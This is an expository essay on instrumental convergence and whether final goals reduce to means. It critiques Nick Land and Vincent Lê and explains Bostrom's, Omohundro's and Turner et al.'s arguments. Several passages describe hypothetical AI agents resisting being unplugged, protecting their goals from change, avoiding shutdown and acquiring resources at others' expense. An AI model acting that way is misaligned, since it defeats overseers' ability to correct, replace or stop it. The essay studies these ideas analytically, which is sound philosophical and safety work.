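# Whether only instrumental goals exist: instrumental convergence and the argument that final goals reduce to means

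## Final goals, instrumental goals and the question of whether both exist

A final goal (also called a terminal goal or an end) is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal, or means, is something it pursues because that helps bring about something else. The distinction is at least as old as Plato, and ethics, decision theory and much speculation about advanced artificial intelligence depend on it. Writers on AI have observed that agents with very different final goals would often need the same means, such as staying in existence, gathering resources and becoming more intelligent. Most of them take this to be a fact only about means, but the British philosopher Nick Land concludes that these shared means are the only real purposes and that supposedly final goals grow out of them. In this report, the reduction thesis is the claim that there are no final goals distinct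 from instrumental ones. At least four different claims fit that description, and they need different evidence.

### Telling a means from an end

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes someone who wants chocolate, and therefore wants to drive to the supermarket, get into her car and have her keys. When she hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop, she no longer wants to drive or have her keys, but she still wants chocolate, so she orders a chocolate pizza. David Hume had described the same loss of desire in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He wrote that a person's willing of a means is "only secondary", and that she becomes indifferent to it once she learns that it will not produce the effect she wants.

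A better test, which we can call the substitution test, is to ask whether the agent would still want a step if she could have the further result without it. If the chocolate were already on the kitchen table, she would have no need to drive to get it, so the drive was a means. If she would go for a drive anyway because she likes driving, she also wanted it for itself. A sceptic may suspect that she only ever wanted the pleasure, not the chocolate. We can test this by asking whether she would still care about the chocolate if a pill gave her the same pleasure.

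Plato's *Republic* contains an early version of this test. Socrates' companion Glaucon sorts goods into three kinds: those people welcome for their own sake, such as joy and harmless pleasures; those they love both for their own sake and for their consequences, such as understanding, sight and health; and burdens they accept only for the rewards, such as exercise, medical treatment and making money. He then asks where justice belongs. He imagines a ring that makes its wearer invisible, so that a man can take what he likes without suffering for it. On the cynical view that Glaucon defends for the sake of argument, anyone with the ring would abandon justice, which would show that justice had only ever been a means. Glaucon also imagines a perfectly just man who has a reputation for the greatest injustice and is whipped and tortured on the rack instead of honoured. If that man stays just until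 death, he cannot be doing so for the rewards.

Glaucon's middle group matters most to the reduction thesis because it shows that a goal can be both final and instrumental. Even if health or survival were proved useful for nearly everything, people might also want it for itself.

The test is limited because it requires an answer about a situation that may never arise, and ordinary choices seldom provide one. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and care about her health. Her choice is consistent with both explanations, and only an option like equally healthy ice cream would show which is right. The test also doesn't work when one thing is part of another. In *A Fresh Start*, a commentary on the *Republic*, McAleer points out that driving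 to the golf course is a means to a round of golf, while putting is part of the round. Nobody could have the round without putting, so nothing can be substituted for it.

A final goal also need not override everything else the agent wants. Yudkowsky's essay describes a man who wants to save his sister's life but would not do so if it meant that a black hole swallowed the Earth. He still wants her to live for its own sake, but in this case the other things he wants outweigh it. To avoid this confusion, Yudkowsky distinguishes utility from expected utility, which English does not clearly separate. An outcome's utility is how much the agent wants it, and the agent calculates an action's expected utility from the utilities and probabilities of its possible outcomes. In this scheme, instrumental value is a shortcut for planning. A state is worth aiming for because it usually leads to an outcome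 with high utility, and the agent should stop aiming for it when it doesn't.

Machine-learning researchers draw much the same distinction. A reward function assigns each state a number for how good it is in itself. A value function assigns each state the total reward the agent can expect from then on, so it includes the state's worth as a means. Marklund and colleagues, who measure this total against the best achievable average reward, give an example with three states. A "common" state has a reward of 0, an instrumental state has a reward of −1, and a terminal state has a large reward M. The agent has to pass through the instrumental state to reach the terminal one. It then returns to the common state, where it typically waits a long time before it can move on.

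Suppose that M is 100 and the average wait is 100 steps. An agent that keeps going round collects 99 points in about 102 steps, or a little under 1 per step. Now suppose that someone specifies the rewards slightly wrongly and credits the instrumental state with M/20, which is 5. Under these mistaken rewards, going round still earns about 1 per step, but staying in the instrumental state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there forever and receives a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this environment. Let the mistaken reward be (1 − β) × reward + β × value. If β stays above some fixed minimum, however small, the agent ends up stuck in the instrumental state once M is large enough and the wait is long enough.

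The example counts against the view that the distinction between final and instrumental goals is merely verbal, because two agents that differ only in whether they treat a state as a means or as an end behave in opposite ways. It cannot show that people or animals have final goals, because the modellers stipulated the true rewards.

### Final value and intrinsic value

Philosophers have often used "intrinsic" as the opposite of "instrumental". Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that this conflates two questions: whether people value a thing as an end or for the sake of something else, and whether its value comes from the thing itself or from another source. Final value belongs to the first question and intrinsic value to the second, so a thing can have final value without intrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002)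 cites Shelly Kagan's example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen may well be good for its own sake, but that value comes from its history.

Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts the separation but amends it. Her character Rudolph values his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage. He values it neither simply for itself nor for its effects, so it is neither an end nor a means to him. Valuing something for the sake of something else is therefore not always valuing it as a means. She adds that things can have instrumental value that nobody recognises, as penicillin did for millennia, and that a miser can value money for its own sake although its worth lies in what it buys.

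The reduction thesis is a claim about what agents pursue, so a proof that nothing has intrinsic value would not establish it. The miser would still have money as a final goal, foolishly or not.

Korsgaard also discusses a harder case, luxurious instruments, which people value for their own sake on condition that they are useful. Her example is a beautifully enamelled frying pan. Here Hume's criterion and the substitution test give different answers. If the pan stopped working, its owner might well lose interest in it, which makes it look like a means by Hume's criterion. But she might still want to cook with it even if dinner appeared every evening without it, so by the substitution test it is partly an end. Usefulness can be a condition of wanting something without being the only reason for wanting it, so "we would not value this if it were useless" does not imply "we value this only for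 its use."

### Two theses about intelligent agents

Hume also supplied the account of reasoning behind the modern debate. He wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", meaning that reason can show what causes what but never moves anyone to act by itself. He thought a desire could be contrary to reason only if it rested on a false belief or led someone to choose means that would not work. He therefore held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

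Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this picture into two theses about artificial minds. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, so a very intelligent machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on an island. He allows exceptions, since a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that Hume's view of motivation can support the thesis but isn't required for it, because even if beliefs alone could sometimes motivate, a strong enough standing desire might override them. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are likely to be built. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguishes a weak form, that for any tractable goal there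 is a possible agent that has it, from a strong form, that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient. Someone can accept the weak form and still think that odd goals would make an agent twisted or inefficient.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. The second is hard to reconcile with any reduction of ends to means, since an agent without final goals would have nothing to keep unchanged. Bostrom observes that humans often seem to want survival partly for its own sake, but a machine might place no final value on survival and still protect itself to get its work done. It could behave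 just like a machine that valued survival for its own sake, until someone offered it a way to get the work done without surviving.

Steve Omohundro had made a similar list earlier in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which calls such tendencies "drives" because they will be present in advanced AI systems unless something explicitly counteracts them. His later paper, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), groups them under self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement, and illustrates them with a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot resists being unplugged, because it would then win no games. It seeks computing power, money for chess books and tutors, faster search algorithms and eventually a better design for itself. It also resists attempts to make it care about checkers, because it would then play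 less chess. Omohundro describes all of these as instrumental subgoals. Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an inner tug of the kind people feel. He gives the example of filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent goal in modern societies even though nobody has a drive to do it.

Bostrom's wording moves from the claim that certain means would help with most goals to the claim that agents will pursue those means, and this step needs its own defence. Thorstad (2026) separates the two claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. If these values are final goals, then an agent's final goals determine how far it will go to pursue even the most useful means,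 and a list of convergent means is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

### Four versions of the reduction thesis

Bostrom and Omohundro both assume that agents have final goals and ask what follows. The reduction thesis is an objection to that assumption, and it has four versions.

- (a) Wanting an end already is wanting its means. There is one act of will, which takes in the end together with whatever the end requires, and no separate wanting of the end alone.
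- (b) Every goal is a means to some further goal. Whatever a person wants, there is always something else that she wants it for.
- (c) Every final goal began as a means. Creatures, or the processes that shaped them, first favoured a thing for its usefulness, and the attachment to the thing itself came later.
- (d) Competition or reflection leaves only goals that serve as means. Agents may start with all sorts of ends, but rivals outcompete those who spend effort on useless ones, or the agents think harder and give the useless ones up.

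Only (b) denies outright that anyone now has a final goal. Monroe Beardsley defended a similar claim, that all value is extrinsic, but he was writing about the worth of things, not the motives of agents. Whether (a) is true depends on what willing is, so no discovery about evolution or computers would settle it. (c) is a claim about history, and it could be true of every goal even if final goals exist. A miser, for example, first wants money for what it can buy and later wants it for its own sake. (d) is a forecast that assumes final goals exist today. Its version about reflection conflicts with the strong form of orthogonality, which rules out any goal that an agent must abandon in order to think well.

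Evidence for one version is easily mistaken for evidence for another. A good evolutionary explanation of how people came to love their children supports (c) but not (b), because a parent who would accept no substitute for the child's welfare has a final goal, regardless of where the love came from.

The four versions are also ambiguous between two similar-sounding but incompatible claims, "there are no ends" and "the means are the true ends". One of Yudkowsky's examples of a view that orthogonality excludes is that any AI will turn out to pursue only its own survival "as a final end". Someone who holds this view accepts that final goals exist but thinks there is only one. The same is true of someone who replaces survival with intelligence or growth. If she chooses intelligence, she has to say that agents would still want more of it even if they could get all its benefits without it. That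 is a substantial claim about agents, and it may be false.

Someone who says that there are no ends has a different difficulty. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, explains convergent means through Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, on which a condition is necessary only if some end is to come about. A saw must be hard if it is to cut, but otherwise there is no reason for it to be hard. If means are necessary only in that sense, someone who denies that there are ends needs another account of what makes something a means.

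## Nick Land's argument that the means are the only real purposes

Nick Land claims that the only ends are the means nearly every agent needs, and that anything else people call a final goal is an overgrown means. Land became known in the 1990s through the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group at the University of Warwick. According to Prospect's *Nick Land the alt writer*, most of its members treated cybernetics as a fun way to praise the internet and write science fiction, while Land always had a post-human world in mind. His later work is a right-wing critique of liberal humanism that he calls the Dark Enlightenment. He attacked the orthogonality thesis in short posts on his blog *Outside in*, also known as Xenosystems, in 2013 and the years just after.

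### The argument step by step

Land never set the argument out in order. Its central passage is in his post "Against Orthogonality", which the blogger Malcolm Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. The seven premises are drawn from that passage and four other posts. The letters refer to the four versions of the reduction thesis: (a) wanting an end is wanting its means, (b) every goal is a means, (c) every final goal began as a means, and (d) competition or reflection leaves only means.

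1. Almost any final goal requires self-preservation, efficiency, resources and creativity ("Against Orthogonality"). This supports (a), but only if wanting an end includes wanting what it requires.
2. Every final goal in nature is an instrumental goal that grew out of proportion ("Against Orthogonality"). This supports (c).
3. There are no purposes to find outside nature ("Against Orthogonality"). This supports none of the four by itself, but it is meant to rule out exceptions.
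4. An intelligence acts on itself when it thinks, so a superintelligence would not leave a stupid goal unexamined ("Stupid Monsters", "More Thought"). This supports the half of (d) that concerns reflection.
5. An intelligence that uses itself to improve itself will outcompete one that serves any other goal ("Against Orthogonality"). This supports the half of (d) that concerns competition.
6. Nobody can consistently trust anything above intelligence as a guide to what to do ("Intelligence and the Good", "Will-to-Think"). This also supports (d), through reflection.
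7. Whatever anyone consistently wants, the way to it leads through greater intelligence ("Will-to-Think"). This supports (a), on the same condition as the first premise.

Land concludes that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes" and that what we really want is Pythia, his name for a superintelligence, after the priestess at Delphi. His premises don't support the claim that all goals are instrumental, and he has to reject that claim, because he writes in "More Thought" that intelligence "has to be a value for itself", which makes it a final goal.

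### Where Land argues and where he asserts

Land takes the list of shared means from Omohundro, and few of his opponents would dispute it. He states the claim about nature in a single sentence: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." Hypertrophy is the medical term for the overgrowth of a tissue. Land does not examine any final goals to show that they grew this way.

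Pollack thinks the sentence may be true. If naturalism is right, he writes, then altruism, justice and love are adaptations that helped our ancestors' genes to spread, and their pull on our consciences is a trick of our wiring. But no ancestral mother was trying to spread her genes, though caring for her child had that effect. So even this familiar story doesn't quite show that her care began as an instrumental goal.

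Land also asserts that a search outside nature for "sovereign purposes" does not have "the slightest prospect of success". Pollack calls this a statement of faith, since Land may be right but cannot know it. Pollack believes that only God could supply a purpose above nature. If there is no such purpose, he says, he is free to choose his own goals, and he would choose goals such as the health and harmony of human societies over the growth of intelligence. That is a fair answer to Land, because under naturalism the Omohundro drives have no more authority than love of one's neighbour.

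Both writers make the orthogonality thesis sound more mystical than it is. Land describes it as the claim that values are "transcendent in relation to intelligence", and then argues as if a value outside intelligence had to come from outside nature. Omohundro's chess robot is a counterexample, because its goal of winning games comes from its programmers, who are part of nature. The goal is also independent of the robot's intelligence, which is all that orthogonality requires.

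In "Stupid Monsters", Land doubts that the paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a superintelligence with a pointless goal, could exist. He argues that an advanced intelligence's thinking is "(irreducibly) an action upon itself" and would extend to its goals. "More Thought" connects this idea with the Confucian ideal of self-cultivation. As evidence, Land notes that natural selection favoured humans who spread their genes, yet humans did not come to care about spreading them as widely as possible, and that Moses failed to fix his people's values for the long run. These examples show that the process or person that shapes an agent can fail to determine what it ends up wanting, but not that agents converge on wanting intelligence. Many people who use contraception, for instance, spend the time they save on pursuits unrelated to increasing intelligence, such as gardening.

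Land also asserts, without showing it, that self-improving intelligences win. He doesn't compare actual rivals or estimate the resources they would use. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips would also have reason to improve itself, since a more intelligent machine could make more of them. Whether it would lose to a machine whose only goal was self-improvement depends on how much of its resources it had to use for paperclips, and how soon.

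"Will-to-Think" contains more of an argument. Land wrote it in answer to a blogger called Nyan, who had distinguished the questions of whether an unconstrained intelligence explosion is possible, feasible and desirable. Land thinks these questions are only superficially separate, because a will to think has to make itself wanted in order to exist. The will-to-think is his term for the desire to become more intelligent even if this changes one's present values, and he illustrates it with a pill that would greatly enhance Gandhi's mind but might alter what Gandhi cares about. He asks whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. He thinks any answer but no is "self-destructively contradictory", because someone who has thought about the question has already relied on thought, and someone who hasn't has no reasons to offer. In "Intelligence and the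 Good" he says more bluntly that "we might as well all give up now" if even a confused struggle towards greater intelligence is not good.

This isn't enough to establish Land's conclusion. A patient who asks a surgeon whether to have an operation relies on the surgeon's judgement without committing herself to as much surgery as possible. In the same way, someone can use her intelligence to decide what to do with her life without making the growth of that intelligence her highest aim, since she needs only enough of it to decide well.

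Land then asks which side will win, those who accept the will-to-think or those who refuse it. Reza Negarestani, a philosopher who also believes that true intelligence must be able to reshape its own goals, rejects this style of argument. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), he accuses Land of holding a position that is immune to reasons. The complaint is fair when applied to the question of who will win. An accurate forecast of who will survive would support version (d), but it would give the losers no reason to think that they wanted the wrong things.

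Land ends with an inference: "Whatever we want (consistently) leads through Pythia. Thus, what we really want, is Pythia." The inference is invalid as it stands. Everyone who flies out of a small island may have to change planes at the same airport, but it does not follow that they really want to go there. Most would take a direct flight if an airline offered one. Land needs two further premises: that wanting an end includes wanting the means to it, and that wanting the means in this way amounts to wanting them for their own sake. A Kantian might grant the first premise but not the second.

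### What "real" could mean

Land's claim that the Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes can be read in three ways, depending on what "real" means. If it means "existing", the claim contradicts his own premise about nature, because an instrumental value that has grown into a terminal value is now a terminal value, so there are terminal values besides the drives. If it means "original", the claim becomes version (c), which doesn't establish what people want now, just as the Latin origin of French doesn't mean that French speakers are speaking Latin. If it means "lasting", the claim is version (d), a prediction.

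The list of drives also looks incomplete without some other goal. Efficiency is a relation between what an agent gets and what it uses, so the agent must want to get something before it can be efficient. Similarly, what counts as a resource depends on what the agent wants to do. Land deals with this by putting intelligence above all the other Omohundro drives, which in his view it uses to improve itself.

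That gives the drives a purpose, provided that "more intelligence" is a definite goal. In "What is Intelligence?", Land describes intelligence as the local reduction of disorder, a process that corrects itself by feedback and guides things into improbable states. But many states are improbable, including a solar system full of paperclips. Land's description doesn't specify which of them a growing intelligence should bring about, and on the orthogonalist view, a final goal is needed to specify that.

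### The orthogonalist reply

An orthogonalist can reply to Land that nobody disputed that agents share means. Bostrom put the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses in the same paper and saw no conflict between them. Two machines may both gather energy and computing power, but one will use them to make paperclips and the other to prove theorems.

The reply answers the first and last of Land's premises by showing that even if every goal requires more resources and more intelligence, the goals remain distinct from what they require. It doesn't answer his premise that every final goal began as a means, which could be true of both paperclip makers and theorem provers. Nor does it answer his premises that growth-seeking agents will outcompete the rest and that a mind that thinks long enough will drop an arbitrary goal.

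Some of Land's sympathisers have retreated to this narrower position. The 2026 post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* separates a logical form of orthogonality from an empirical one. It "entirely" concedes the logical form, which is that a brilliant paperclip maximiser exists somewhere among all possible minds. It objects to treating the empirical form as the default, which would mean assuming that arbitrary goals are still a plausible result after realistic training, self-modification and competition. Conceding the logical form considerably weakens Land's position, because his conclusion was about all real purposes, while the remaining dispute is over which of the possible agents will appear and last.

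### Capital as a means that became an end

Land's favourite example of a means turning into an end is the economy. Pollack describes the ordinary view, that an economy produces things so that people can escape hunger and poverty and have time for whatever matters more to them. In "Monkey Business" (2013), Land responds to a version of this view from the writer Michael Anissimov, who had argued that the economy should serve something beyond itself. Land replies that modernity consists of a means-ends reversal, in which tools first made for other purposes come to "dominate the social process", until maximising resources is its own goal. "Monkey business" is his term for what he thinks humans would otherwise do, such as compete for status and mates. Capitalism, he writes, "disguises itself as better monkey business", so shoppers pursue their evolved desires and industry grows as a result.

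Land later put the point more strongly in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*: "Capital revolutionizes itself more thoroughly than any extrinsic 'revolution' possibly could." Land's accelerationism is the view that this process should go faster.

The philosopher Vincent Lê explains the mechanism in more detail in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*. Competition forces producers to put most of their profits into better means of production instead of their own consumption. Suppose two weavers make the same profit, and one spends it on good dinners while the other buys a faster loom. The second can soon sell cloth at a price the first cannot match, so the first has to buy a faster loom too or go out of business. The better looms bring in profits, which pay for still better looms. Lê adds that competition also shows which looms are better, because improvements that work lead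 to lower costs, cheaper goods and higher profits.

This describes well how investment can crowd out consumption, but no weaver in it has to change her final goals. The first weaver buys a loom to keep her livelihood. If someone guaranteed her an income for life, she might well go back to the dinners, so by the substitution test the loom is still a means. The same test applies to firms. If a company with a protected monopoly can profit without improving its looms, and it stops improving them, then the improvement was only a means to profit.

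Land could answer that the purpose belongs to capital as a whole, not to weavers or firms. He has long held, as Lê notes, that capitalism and artificial intelligence have the same structure. But he would then have to show that capital is an agent with goals and not just a process that tends in one direction, as a glacier does. Even if capital did have a goal, the shoppers of "Monkey Business" would still have theirs, since capitalism could not be disguised as a better way to get what they want if they wanted only its growth.

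### Lê's defence through Nietzsche and Mises

Lê wants to prove more than the story about the weavers can show. He argues that any goal-directed action requires means-ends reversal and competitive selection, and that modern industrial capitalism, which he dates from roughly the seventeenth century, is only their fullest development. In this broad sense, he thinks every agent is already a capitalist, though usually an ineffective one.

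Lê finds the idea first in Friedrich Nietzsche's doctrine of the will to power. As he reads it, people have traditionally taken power to be a means to ends they have chosen, when power was the fundamental end all along. He thinks Nietzsche also saw that agents pursue power through contests, in his writings on the ancient Greek *agon*, experimental science and natural selection. In Lê's opinion, Bostrom and Omohundro come close to the same insight, but they leave out competition and never go on to treat the means as the fundamental end.

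Lê gives the argument more fully in his chapter *Artificial Will*. A goal-directed system can achieve its ends only through such means as cognitive enhancement, creativity and resource acquisition, which he identifies with what Nietzsche calls power. These means are therefore conditions of willing anything at all. All intelligent systems must then have them built in as fundamental drives, and this makes the acquisition of means "the true transcendental end of intelligence". ("Transcendental" is Kant's word for what must be the case if something is to be possible.)

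The argument goes wrong early on. Acting requires some means, but it doesn't always require acquiring more. Someone who wants to finish the cup of tea in her hand already has everything she needs, and cognitive enhancement would not help. An agent that needs more means can work that out when the need arises, so the drive to acquire them need not be built in. Something can also be necessary for reaching every end without being an end itself, just as every conversation requires air but people don't talk in order to breathe.

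Lê expects a different objection. He thinks orthogonalists refuse to place common drives in the essence of intelligence because they don't want to derive an "ought" from an "is". This may be true of some of them, but his argument fails even without that rule. Its premises and conclusion are both about what agents in fact pursue, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

The second support for his view is the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, whose *Human Action* derives economics from the bare idea that people use means to reach ends. Lê calls the book perhaps the greatest work of transcendental philosophy of the twentieth century and regards it as the most systematic Western statement of the will to power. But Mises's idea fits his view poorly, because it defines action by both means and ends and gives no reason to reduce one to the other.

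Lê himself disagrees with Mises on another point. Mises held that the market always comes down to the conscious decisions of individual people, and he rejected the idea that it is an autonomous machine. Lê sides instead with Friedrich Hayek, who saw the market as an order that organises itself without anyone planning it. Lê can hardly do otherwise, because if there were only individuals making decisions, the growth of the means of production could be an ultimate end only if it were somebody's personal aim, and for most people it isn't.

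Nietzsche may not support Lê's reading either. Self-preservation is near the top of Omohundro's list, but in *Beyond Good and Evil* Nietzsche warned against treating it as the basic drive of living things and called it only a frequent consequence of the will to power. Bernard Reginster's reading in *The Affirmation of Life* (2006) departs further from Lê's. He takes the will to power to be a desire to overcome resistance. On this reading, power exists only in the activity of overcoming, so an agent can't accumulate it like a stock of useful things.

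A mountaineer who wants both to reach the summit and to have a hard climb would refuse a helicopter ride to the top. Her desire for difficulty depends on her desire for the summit, because a cliff is an obstacle only to someone who is trying to get past it. Reginster's will to power therefore needs some first-order aim, a desire for a particular thing other than power. An agent with no such aims would have no resistance to overcome.

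A follower of Land might say that the first-order aim is just a pretext. Chess players often try to win for the sake of a good game, and they don't much mind afterwards who won. This is partly right, and it suggests that the first-order aim need not always be a final goal. But the struggle itself is still an end, and some ways of acquiring means would spoil it. Our mountaineer turned down the helicopter, and a chess player who wants a good game will not ask a computer for the winning moves.

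### Land's qualification

Land told Lê that he agreed with a huge amount of this but had a reservation about history. Libertarians had explained why unrestrained capitalism was the only system that made sense, he said, yet they had ended up on the political margins nearly everywhere. Governments, in his view, treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs, and they spend the eggs on other projects instead of reinvesting them in production. He thinks it is a delusion that capitalism has to win because nothing else makes sense. He reminded Lê that Nietzsche, too, had thought his own culture was sick and in crisis, not steadily gaining power.

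Land also took from the anthropologist Pierre Clastres, by way of Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, the idea that capitalism could emerge in any human society and that societies' institutions exist to prevent it. On this view, capitalism emerges where a society has failed to stop it. Land's main example is China, which he says was "stupendously good at stopping capitalism happening" until a century of foreign humiliation destroyed its ability to do so. He thinks capitalism began in northern Italy because the city states there could not agree on anything, so a military engineer turned away by one city could sell his invention to its rival.

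This weakens Lê's thesis more than Land seems to notice. If Chinese society held the reversal in check for centuries, then hundreds of millions of people farmed, traded, governed and wrote poetry without it, so the reversal cannot be a condition of goal-directed action. The golden eggs also count against Land's own thesis, because people who spend the proceeds of industry on other projects are treating capital as a means, and they must want those projects for some reason other than the growth of capital.

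Lê tried to reconcile the two positions by comparing capitalism to a track that nobody can leave, along which politics can only speed up or slow down movement. Slowing down can achieve containment at most. Land said that Lê had it exactly right, and likened the problem to the Calvinist one of how human choices can matter if God has already settled the outcome. He thought providence was the stronger side. Yet he had also said that if the West collapsed and China dominated the world, its government would probably lock capitalism down again, "with competition off". On that account, whether the means take over depends on whether rivals remain.

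## Why agents with different goals need the same means

Land's argument starts from the premise that almost any final goal requires self-preservation, resources and the other Omohundro drives. Everyday cases make this plausible. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies a book on superintelligence, compares AI systems to drivers, who have different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel. It is harder to say which means are useful for most goals, how often agents will pursue them, and why. Several researchers have tried to answer these questions with proofs, and they disagree about how much of Omohundro's list is correct.

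### One outcome or three

Suppose an agent must choose between two paths. The left path leads to a single outcome, A, and the right path leads to a further choice among B, C and D. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we draw the value it places on each outcome independently at random from the same continuous distribution, which makes the chance of a tie zero. Each outcome then has a 1/4 chance of being the agent's favourite. The agent goes right if its favourite is B, C or D, which has probability 3/4. If there were 99 outcomes on the right, the probability would be 99/100.

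Counting gives the same answer without probabilities. Four different values, say 10, 7, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In 6 of them A gets the 10 and the agent goes left, and in the other 18 it goes right.

Suppose we learn that this agent wants only A. It will go left every time, and the three options on the right are of no use to it. The figure of 3/4 described our ignorance of its goal, or the share of a large population of agents with different goals who would go right, so it is irrelevant once we know the goal. No agent in that population needs to want the right-hand path for its own sake. An agent that likes C best goes right because C is there, and would go left if someone moved C to the left, so going right is a means by the substitution test.

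### Rewards that come later

Most real choices affect which choices come afterwards. Researchers usually model this with a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action in each state, the probabilities of the states that may follow. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in every state. The last ingredient is a discount rate, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much later rewards count. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on receives a total of

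R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

An optimal policy maximizes the expected total discounted reward. The optimal value of a state, V*(s), is the largest expected total that any policy can achieve from that state. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 2 if γ is 0.5.

At the fork, extra options attract an agent only if it cares about what happens after its next step. Suppose each path begins with a corridor that has its own reward, and the outcomes lie beyond it. As the discount factor γ approaches 0, the agent comes to care only about which corridor has the higher reward. If rewards are random, it is as likely to prefer the left corridor as the right.

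### POWER and the symmetry argument

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used this model to work out what optimal policies usually have in common. They understand power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they define a measure of it, which they write in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The E is an average over many possible reward functions. For each one, we find the highest total reward an agent could get starting from s, then subtract the reward of s itself, since the agent can't change it. The factor in front converts the total into an average per future step, because the weights on future rewards, γ, γ², γ³, ..., add up to γ/(1 − γ).

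Their main example is a small world in which the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or switch off for good. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that has switched off gets the same reward for ever, which averages 1/2, so the off state has a POWER of 1/2. The room on the right has two places where the agent can settle, and it will pick the one with the higher reward. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so the POWER there is 2/3. The room on the left also has two places, but the agent can't stay in one of them and can visit it only every other step. The place where it can stay has a POWER of about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

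These numbers depend on how we chose the rewards. If we were certain that the agent got reward only from being off, the off state would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a result that holds for any starting reward function. They look at all the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states, as we did with the four values.

The proof pairs each state on the left with one on the right, so that anything the agent can do on the left has an equivalent on the right. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards within each pair makes going right strictly better, because the rewards that favoured the left are now on the right. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so each reordering that favours the left has its own partner that favours the right. The reorderings that favour the right are therefore at least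 as numerous. The room on the right also has an extra place to settle, so for some reward functions the reorderings that favour the right form a strict majority.

The same reasoning shows that most reorderings favour either room over switching off. For agents that care only about their long-run average reward (γ = 1), the matching can be looser and the result covers many more environments. If such an agent could settle in any of 1,000 states with different rewards, one of which is being off, then being off is best in only one of every thousand reorderings. In the video game Pac-Man, most reorderings favour keeping the player alive, although few of them resemble the game's actual scoring. Keeping options open can also make an agent careful. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room would usually avoid immediately breaking a vase, since a broken vase leaves it fewer possible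 futures.

The theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states, that the agent always knows which one it is in, and that its policy is optimal. The part of the world with more options must also contain an exact copy of the part with fewer. The version that applies at every discount rate further requires that the agent can enter either part only through the choice in question. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems rarely act optimally, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. They also describe an environment where seeking POWER is suboptimal under most reward functions, which is possible because POWER is an average that a minority of reward functions with a lot to gain can raise. Their best-known suggestion, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else, is a conjecture and not part of the theorem.

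### Goals that nobody shuffled

The theorem describes what would happen if designers used no judgement in choosing a system's rewards, but we want to know what will happen given the choices they are likely to make. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem designer neutrality. Turner and colleagues recognise that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the symmetry argument doesn't establish it.

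In his later paper, Thorstad describes an agent in the world with two rooms who values being off at 3, each place on the left at 2 and each place on the right at 1. She will switch herself off. If we swapped the value of being off with that of a place on the right, she would go right instead, but she acts on the values she has. Thorstad thinks the most natural way to make such swaps relevant is to say that she is lucky, since slightly different training could easily have given her one of the other orderings. Whether that is true depends on how training shapes goals, which the theorem does not address.

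He also has a more playful objection, which he calls the Dreamland Problem. Suppose we replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states. An agent can move freely within it but can never leave, and only does something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, so most reorderings favour going in. Taken at face value, this means we could make most dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland.

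A defender of the theorem would probably answer that any sensible agent would regard a thousand ways of counting sheep as much the same. Thorstad is sympathetic to this answer but points out that it gives up the state-counting style of argument that was supposed to show that agents avoid shutdown. I would add that it also shows that the number of options a place offers depends on which differences an agent might care about, which is a question about final goals.

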